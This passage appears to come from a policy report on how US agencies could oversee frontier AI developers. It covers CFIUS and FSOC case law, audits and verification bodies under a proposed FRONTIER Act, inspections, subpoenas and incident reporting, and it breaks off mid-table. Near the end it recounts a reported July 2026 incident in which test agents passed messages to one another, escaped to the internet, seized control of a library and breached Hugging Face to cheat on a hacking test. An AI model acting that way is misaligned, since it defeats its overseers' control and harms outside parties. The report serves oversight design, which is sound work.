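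*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists the minimum the court required. The government had to tell Ralls what it was about to do, show it the evidence behind the decision, and give it a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls had already met CFIUS officials and submitted its own material, but the court held that this was not enough because a company cannot answer the government's concerns without knowing what they are.

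JD Supra, a legal news site, pointed out two limits to the ruling. The government may withhold classified evidence. Also, most buyers file with CFIUS before they close a deal, so they do not yet have the ownership on which Ralls based its claim. A frontier developer already owns its model, which puts it closer to Ralls than to the usual CFIUS applicant.

On remand, a district judge ordered CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified material, accept a written rebuttal and send the president an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. CFIUS produced 3,487 pages on November 21, 2014, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. That was almost 26 months after Obama's order. The two sides settled in 2015.

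### FSOC's vote and the MetLife case

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a crisis in which trouble at nonbank companies spread through the financial system. It has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it; the chair of the Federal Reserve; the heads of seven other federal financial regulators; and an insurance expert whom the president appoints.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a company for Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its serving voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, vote in favor. With all ten voting seats filled, that means seven votes, so any four members can block a designation. The Treasury Secretary can block one alone but needs six other members to make one. Congress gave daily supervision of designated companies to a single agency, the Federal Reserve, which sets and enforces standards on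 matters such as how much capital they must hold.

Of the four companies FSOC designated in this way (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife), only MetLife sued, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016) noted. FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering designating the company. FSOC's staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from the insurer. In December 2014, the members voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, with the insurance expert voting against.

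In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer set aside FSOC's designation of MetLife. She found that FSOC had departed from its own published guidance in two ways without admitting it. First, FSOC had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, looking at its debts, reliance on short-term funding and existing scrutiny. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences. Second, FSOC had defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. It added up what others stood to lose if MetLife failed, but Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC had not subtracted the collateral that protected some of those others, or estimated the actual losses and how they would spread.

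An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. FSOC's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed, so they offered no reasons for a change. Collyer also ruled against FSOC because it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She held that a reasonable decision had to weigh costs as well as benefits.

The government appealed (National Law Review, *MetLife Wins a Round on the Government’s Dodd-Frank Act SIFI Designation*, 2016) but dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no appeals court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. By October 2018, FSOC had released the other three companies from designation too.

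Dodd-Frank gave FSOC two grounds for designating a company. FSOC relied on the one that required it to trace how the company's distress would cause damage. Under the other, a company's size, activities and connections to others could themselves pose the threat, and Collyer observed that FSOC's reasoning would have fitted that standard. Drafters of AI legislation face a similar choice. A committee that restricted a model because it scored highly on a hacking test might need only the test result if its statute made the capability itself the trigger. If the statute instead required a likely catastrophe, the committee would have to explain who could misuse the model, against which targets, and with what damage.

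### Coordination without a joint vote

Most agencies that share a field never vote together. Fifteen federal agencies have a part in food safety and twelve deal with exports, according to the law-review site Jotwell. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi call this "shared regulatory space" and argue that merging the agencies will not solve the problems that shared powers create, so governments need better ways to coordinate them. Agencies coordinate mainly through four tools.

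A statute can impose a consultation duty, which requires one agency to consult another before it acts. The weakest form, which the AI Kill Switch Act uses, lets the deciding agency reject the advice after hearing it. A stronger form requires the agency to respond to the advice in writing. The strongest requires the other agency's consent, which gives that agency a veto.

Several agencies can issue **joint rules**, a single set of requirements adopted under their separate powers. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued joint rules for cars so that manufacturers could meet limits on greenhouse gases and fuel use with the same designs. Joint rules protect companies from contradictory demands, but every agency has to agree to the text, and each must stay within its own statute.

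Agencies can sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out who handles which cases and what they will tell each other. Treasury and the Department of Agriculture signed one in July 2025 on CFIUS cases involving farmland. A memorandum takes weeks instead of years, but outsiders can rarely enforce it in court, and a new agency head can let it lapse.

Under central review, a White House office collects drafts of important rules, sends them to other agencies for comment and presses for changes before publication. This gives the president a way to settle disputes. The review covers rules but not orders against a single company, so it would not catch a badly judged emergency suspension of a model.

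The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, built on this work in a recommendation to improve joint rulemaking, agreements between agencies and consultation. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of policymaking between agencies, reports that agencies start most coordination voluntarily. That is encouraging for AI, since agencies with a shared problem need not wait for Congress. But voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill, and it is most likely to fail when one agency wants to suspend a model that another is using.

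Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that when Congress requires agencies to coordinate, it can make it unclear who in the executive branch is accountable and weaken the president's control over those agencies. CFIUS largely avoids this problem because the president makes the final decision in public, but FSOC does not, because the president cannot simply overrule its vote to designate a company.

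### Sharing secrets among the members

A joint decision is better informed than a single agency's only if the member agencies can see the same evidence. For frontier models, much of that evidence would be trade secrets or classified intelligence, both of which are hard to share.

Federal law makes it a crime for an official to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so a cautious agency lawyer will often refuse to share company information unless a statute clearly permits it. The CFIUS provisions in the U.S. Code give that permission. Companies' filings are exempt from public-records requests, but the chair can authorize their release to other government bodies, including those of allied countries, when national security requires it. Congress can also see the filings, but a committee must promise confidentiality before it receives a company's proprietary information.

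Companies still have reasons to withhold information even when sharing it is legal. The Defense Department might buy AI systems from a developer's competitors. The Justice Department or the FTC might open a case based on a company's frank account of a security failure. A statute could limit how member agencies use what they learn, but a broad limit would shield companies that had broken the law.

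A model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are the most valuable secret because a thief who copies them has the model. Each additional copy gives thieves another target. The members would seldom need their own copy, since government testers could examine the model on the developer's premises or at one secure site and send the members the results.

The agency that collected classified material usually controls who may see it. Officials need a security clearance and a need to know, and they must read the material in a secure room. A newly hired AI specialist can wait months for clearance, so the people who best understand a model may be unable to read the intelligence about who is trying to steal it. CFIUS reduces the problem by having the Director of National Intelligence combine the intelligence agencies' views into one analysis for its members. The company under review still cannot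 see the classified part, and after *Ralls* the government must give it an unclassified account of its reasons that is detailed enough for the company to answer.

Secrecy also affects the public. Collyer ruled against a council of financial regulators in the MetLife case on March 30, 2016, but issued her opinion under seal. The public knew that the council had lost but could not read her reasons until the court released the opinion on April 7.

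### What would transfer to AI

The CFIUS practice best suited to AI is negotiation backed by a power that officials rarely use. A committee could let a developer release a model if it restricted certain users, tightened its security or admitted an outside monitor, and use suspension only where no condition would work. Written dissents would also be useful, because an AI committee could outvote the only member who understood a test result. In MetLife's case, nine members outvoted the one chosen for knowledge of insurance.

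These timetables would work poorly for advanced AI. FSOC's 17 months might suit an insurer whose business changes slowly, but many models are on the market for less time than that. Even CFIUS's 120 days are too long for an emergency; OpenAI's accident came about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Congress gave FSOC a faster emergency procedure, which lets two-thirds of its members, including the Treasury Secretary, act first and notify the company within 24 hours.

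A deeper difference is that CFIUS approvals are designed to be final. When CFIUS clears a deal, the companies receive a "safe harbor", so the government will not reopen the case unless they misled it or broke their conditions. This works because a merger is a single event, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or remove a safeguard a week after approval, and users may discover abilities that no test found. An AI clearance would therefore have to cover a particular version under stated conditions, and lapse when either changed substantially.

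CFIUS also has leverage over buyers that an AI body would lack. Buyers want clearance because the government could otherwise force a sale years later. A developer whose model is already on the market gains nothing by waiting for a committee, unless the law requires approval before release or makes approval valuable in some other way. An AI committee also could not always undo its mistakes the way the government can by ordering a company to sell a wind farm, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights after a developer publishes them.

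The small number of frontier developers would help an AI committee. In 2025, CFIUS assessed 347 deals and also had to search thousands of possible cases for unreported ones, opening 62 inquiries. An AI committee would already know most of the companies it oversaw, and could keep the same specialists on each company from one model to the next.

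## Auditing and inspection

A body that oversees frontier developers needs to know what happens inside them, so it can send its own inspectors or require the companies to open their records to outside auditors. American lawmakers have mostly preferred auditors. According to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), Illinois has the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, and California will soon certify the evaluators who work with them. The White House accord also relies on auditors and sets a December 31 deadline for hiring them. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed federal scheme.

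### Compliance and adequacy

A frontier developer's safety framework explains how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and the way the company applies it would keep the danger acceptably low.

Suppose a company's safety framework requires staff to ask every new model 50 questions about biological weapons before release. A compliance auditor would pass the company after confirming that staff asked all 50 and recorded the answers. An assessor might notice that the questions come from an undergraduate textbook and don't test whether the model could help with the difficult laboratory steps.

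Compliance is easier to judge because the standard is already written down, but a company that promises little can comply easily. The FRONTIER Act would limit this problem by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer that made a significant change to its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. This test could be very permissive. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, and a developer with tens of billions in sales could argue that its model is worth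 more than that. The assessor would also have to estimate benefits, and safety specialists have no special skill in that. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers, who have a strong incentive to release a dangerous model, would make this cost-benefit judgment themselves when deciding whether to release it.

### The size tiers

The June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives combined compliance and adequacy in a single review. The FRONTIER Act separates them and requires the adequacy assessment only from the biggest companies. It measures company size by revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

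| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Required outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and ongoing adequacy assessment |

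A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a tier. This exempts small firms, but it would also exempt a start-up that had raised $12 billion from investors and spent it all on a secret model, because the start-up would have no revenue. It would need neither kind of review, however dangerous the model was.

The compliance auditor would need proven competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but not a federal license. The auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, but could forbid note-taking and copying and allow the auditor to read material only on its premises. The developer would publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30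 days of receiving it.

### How the IVO system would work

An independent verification organization (IVO) would carry out the adequacy assessment. An applicant for a license would have to give the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and check repairs, and the qualifications of its staff. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. An IVO could hire specialists for parts of the work but would remain responsible for all of it.

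The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limit on its access. The assessment would include models the developer used only internally.

The IVO would report at least every six months, and each report would start a timetable:

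1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The report lists any weaknesses and recommends repairs.
2. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
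4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer files a response with the Under Secretary that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same date it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding, check a repair or examine a model after an incident. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report.

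An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would begin when the IVO reached its conclusion, so a reluctant IVO could delay the referral by continuing to study the evidence, although the bill would also require it to act as soon as practicable.

The bill is weaker where the danger is serious but not imminent. A developer could face daily fines for refusing access or missing a deadline, but the U.S. House text does not plainly require developers to make the repairs that the IVO recommends. A company could meet the deadline by replying on day 14 that it would change nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap, but a developer would probably challenge a large fine based on so little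 text. Trahan now proposes to let the government order specific repairs, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately.

The system could also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first available one received its license. The first report might arrive six months after that, more than two years after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, so if the office never licensed one, the duty to hire one would never begin. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the office's only basis is a single line in the bill's definitions, which makes slow licensing a real possibility.

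### Losing a license and immunity from suit

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. The same would apply if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

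This gives an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it finds. It may also encourage defensive reports, in which the IVO protects itself by listing so many possible problems that officials overlook the serious ones. The licensing rules could reduce this risk by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity.

A licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion in property could not sue the IVO.

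Without immunity, few firms would assess frontier models, because one mistake could bankrupt them and insurers have almost no history from which to price the risk. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful. An IVO with immunity would worry mainly about losing its license, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke it if only two or three other firms could do the work.

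### The developer chooses its assessor

The main weakness of the system is that the developer would hire the IVO. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a developer may not rehire a critical assessor. The pressure to be lenient would be severe in this market because only a handful of companies are very large frontier developers, and losing one client could cost an IVO a fifth of its income.

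Financial auditing has also had conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details of its conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who could impose a similar ban on IVOs.

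The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one.

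Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest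 plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment and repeat measurements. Frontier models are also harder to audit than industrial emissions. A technician can measure the soot from a chimney a second time, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Gujarat had many auditors to draw from, while the United States may have only a few IVOs.

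Trahan's November 2026 revisions to the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators to developers, so developers could no longer choose a lenient one. Removing that choice is the most important lesson from Gujarat. To get the full benefit, Congress should also have developers pay into a common fund from which the government pays the evaluators. The July bill already allows something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce a finding.

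If the government assigns evaluators to companies, an official could send a lenient evaluator to a favored company and a hostile one to a critic of the president. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Choosing randomly among qualified evaluators would leave less room for favoritism. A term of about three years would give each evaluator time to learn how a company works.

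### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have already let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

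OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. OpenAI says it had supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, with testers using their own methods. Embedded evaluators can also examine how the company uses and monitors a model.

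Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal. In a review published in October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For an earlier review, METR saw five passages removed from the public version of another risk report, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains. Someone with only the public documents could not have fully checked METR's conclusions.

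Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, which can demand a bank's records and order it to change its practices, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. METR is freer to inform the public, since bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Trahan's revisions would legally require the largest developers to allow embedded access, so a company could not end it after a critical report.

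Evaluators can also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict how evaluators copy and store records, though these restrictions could make an honest assessment harder. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for the group to criticize a developer than for a firm that depends on developers' fees.

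### When government inspectors need a warrant

A government inspector can enter a developer's offices if the company agrees. If it refuses, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, usually requires a warrant from a judge.

The leading case on whether inspectors need a warrant is *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A federal workplace-safety inspector asked to search the working area of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, and the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. A statute authorized the search, but the Supreme Court held that the inspector still needed a warrant. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency only has to show that it chose the business under a reasonable and neutral plan, not that the business probably broke the law. A plan to inspect every very large frontier developer once a year would probably qualify.

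The Court made an exception for closely regulated industries in *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police found stolen car parts. The government can inspect such a business without a warrant if it has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and needs surprise inspections to do so. The statute must also tell owners to expect inspections, and it must limit the time, place and scope of those inspections.

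The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. It said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because nothing about running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Outside those industries, a business must normally have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing.

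Frontier developers have a weaker claim to privacy than hotels because their work is more dangerous, but a stronger one because the federal government has hardly regulated them. A detailed statute might eventually make them a closely regulated industry, but inspectors would be wise to get warrants until a court agreed that it had. For example, if Homeland Security wanted to confirm a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act, it could ask a judge for a warrant while its inspectors were traveling to the data center. The Constitution also allows entry without a warrant in an emergency, when waiting would put lives at risk.

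Hiring private assessors doesn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. A developer could similarly argue that it covers inspections by an IVO that the law forced the developer to admit. The government would answer that fines under the FRONTIER Act require a lawsuit, so a judge would hear the developer's objections before it had to pay. That is a good answer, but a developer that refused access and lost could owe $1 million for each day it refused.

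### Protecting trade secrets

An inspector or auditor with lawful access may see information worth billions of dollars, such as training methods or model weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government may therefore have to compensate the owner if it discloses the secret or lets a competitor use it.

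Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law let companies mark such data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that breaking that guarantee could amount to a taking of Monsanto's property. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 to allow broader disclosure, because it knew the new terms and still chose to seek permission to sell its products.

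An AI statute should specify in advance which officials and outside experts may see a developer's information, and what they may publish. Even clear terms would leave some constitutional risk. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the sale of raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property. A developer could argue that selling software is more like selling raisins than selling a dangerous pesticide.

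The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets, security details and some other sensitive material from the public version of an IVO's report, but they would have to describe and justify each removal. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was excessive, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The reports and supporting material that the Under Secretary received would be exempt from public-records requests.

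The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full report on request. But the bill's list of violations that carry fines omits the duty to give them this access. The list also includes a paragraph about state attorneys general, which a developer cannot violate. This is probably a drafting error. As the bill stands, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to hand over the full report, but could not fine it for refusing.

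## Compelled testimony, records and incident reports

Outside auditors depend on a developer's cooperation. When a company won't cooperate, many agencies can issue an administrative subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that needs no judge's approval in advance. No federal agency has a subpoena power written for frontier AI. Congress could create such a power or rely on reports that companies must file.

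### How an administrative subpoena works

An agency can issue a subpoena only if a statute gives it that power. The Federal Trade Commission has several powers to demand evidence. In January 2024 it used one of them to order OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to supply information about their AI partnerships. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a subpoena power of its own. A typical case runs as follows:

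1. The agency serves a subpoena that describes the records or names the witness it wants, and sets a date, often a few weeks away.
2. The company complies, negotiates a narrower demand or objects.
3. If the company still refuses, the agency asks a federal district court to enforce the subpoena.
4. If the judge orders the company to comply and it doesn't, it is in contempt of court. The judge can then impose daily fines, or jail a witness who refuses to testify.

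Companies seldom defeat an agency's demand for records in court. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department their wage records, arguing that the Fourth Amendment required evidence that they had broken the law. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the department only had to show that Congress had authorized the investigation, that the records were relevant and that the demand was not excessive.

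*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) applied a similar test to reports. The FTC had told salt producers to file reports showing they were obeying an earlier order about their prices. The Court upheld the demand and said an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

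Under this test, a subpoena for "everything about AI safety" might fail, but one for all security alerts from a particular test between May and July would almost certainly succeed. Courts are less strict about subpoenas than about inspections because the company searches its own files and can object to a judge before it faces punishment.

A company that contests a subpoena can delay the evidence for months, even if it eventually loses. A subpoena also can't recover records that no longer exist. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but routine deletion before anyone expects an investigation usually isn't. AI agents can produce enormous logs, so a useful statute would require developers to keep them after an incident. The FRONTIER Act has rules for keeping audit and assessment reports but none for these logs.

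### Who can refuse to answer

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. The danger of prosecution has to be real, and fear of losing a job or a civil lawsuit is not enough. A witness doesn't have to prove guilt to claim the privilege.

Corporations have had no privilege against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee. An engineer could therefore refuse to explain a message about a dangerous test, but the company would still have to produce the message.

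The government can overcome an individual's refusal to testify by granting immunity. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors can't use the compelled testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, against the witness. They can still bring charges, but they must prove that all their evidence came from an independent source, which can be very hard. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide, because his immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

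A federal agency needs the Attorney General's approval before it can grant immunity. In a cross-agency body, Homeland Security might want an engineer's account the same day to stop an attack, while Justice might want to protect a later prosecution. A law could require Justice to answer requests for approval within a day or two.

Attorney-client privilege gives companies strong protection for confidential communications made to get legal advice. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's response team included outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, among them the security company CrowdStrike. Some of that work may be privileged. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so OpenAI could not withhold a server log by sending it to a lawyer.

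### Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives no official the power to subpoena documents or compel testimony. The Under Secretary could request an independent verification organization's full report and supporting materials, or order a new assessment after an incident, but only for very large developers. The Attorney General could sue a developer and then obtain evidence through the ordinary court process, but that process is slow.

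The bill relies mainly on incident reports. In its text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

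A frontier developer of any size would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Members of the public could file reports too. Large developers would have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

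A developer that failed to report would face the bill's daily fines. The bill also penalizes false statements in several documents, including the reports developers publish when they release a model, but it doesn't expressly ban false statements in incident reports. But a general federal law already makes it a crime to lie to an agency about something important.

These duties are broader than California's. Under Senate Bill 53, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). California requires them to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a developer would have to report a loss of control that hurt nobody.

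The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the bill doesn't clearly let the Under Secretary define the term by rule. A court might have to decide what it means after a developer had already left an incident unreported.

The FRONTIER Act also wouldn't require the Under Secretary to send incident reports to CISA, the FBI or the intelligence agencies. The Under Secretary would have to restrict the reports to staff with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. By contrast, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires CISA to share reports with other federal agencies, and lets it subpoena a company it believes has failed to report. Combining a reporting duty with a subpoena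 power would fill the largest gap in the FRONTIER Act.

Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her proposal to embed outside evaluators in the largest companies would reduce the need for subpoenas, because the evaluators would already be there when something went wrong. They would still need a duty to report what they saw, and they couldn't compel employees to testify under oath.

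### Two models for a review board

The government learns from an incident report that something has happened, but finding out why can take much longer. The United States has tried two kinds of board to investigate causes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Congress gave it the power to enter accident sites, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. It identifies the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which other agencies and companies may reject. It can't fine anyone or issue safety rules.

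No one may use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives companies less reason to fight the report's conclusions, while victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. Manufacturers and airlines often lend the NTSB technical experts, but it doesn't let their lawyers or insurers take part in the investigation. An AI board could do the same, since a developer's engineers will often understand its systems best.

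The Cyber Safety Review Board was much weaker and had no subpoena power. President Biden ordered Homeland Security to create it in 2021, with members from government and private companies. Its best-known report, published in 2024, found that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials. The board was able to produce this critical report without a subpoena because Microsoft cooperated, but a company with more to hide could have declined to take part.

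The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The department could do this easily because the board was created by an executive order and its members served at the department's discretion. The National Transportation Safety Board has its own statute, staff and budget, so abolishing it would take an act of Congress.

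The NTSB is the better template for AI, but an AI board would need to work faster. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month but often takes more than a year to finish a report. By then, a developer may have replaced the AI model several times. An AI board could publish urgent recommendations within weeks and the full report later.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident shows why it matters when a duty to report begins. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

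The attack followed two months of warning signs, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In May, AI agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal software library, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in the library to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access around that time.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The library crashed on July 4, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

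Agents found another way onto the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI received a new alert on July 19, found the connection on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organizations than the company first reported, as described in ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The earlier warnings became news only in late August, with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior behind the attack.

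If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the incident would probably have counted as a loss of control. But OpenAI could have argued that the 72-hour reporting period started late. If it started on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after the company told the public. If it started on July 5, when staff found that agents had taken over the library, the report would have been due on July 8, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

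OpenAI could reasonably have argued against the earlier date. Its staff had shut down the library and revoked the agents' credentials, so they might have believed they were still in control. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. The law usually treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, but the bill doesn't say which employee's belief starts the reporting period.

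The table compares the evidence that each power might have produced, assuming that the relevant law or board had existed.

| Power | Evidence | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|
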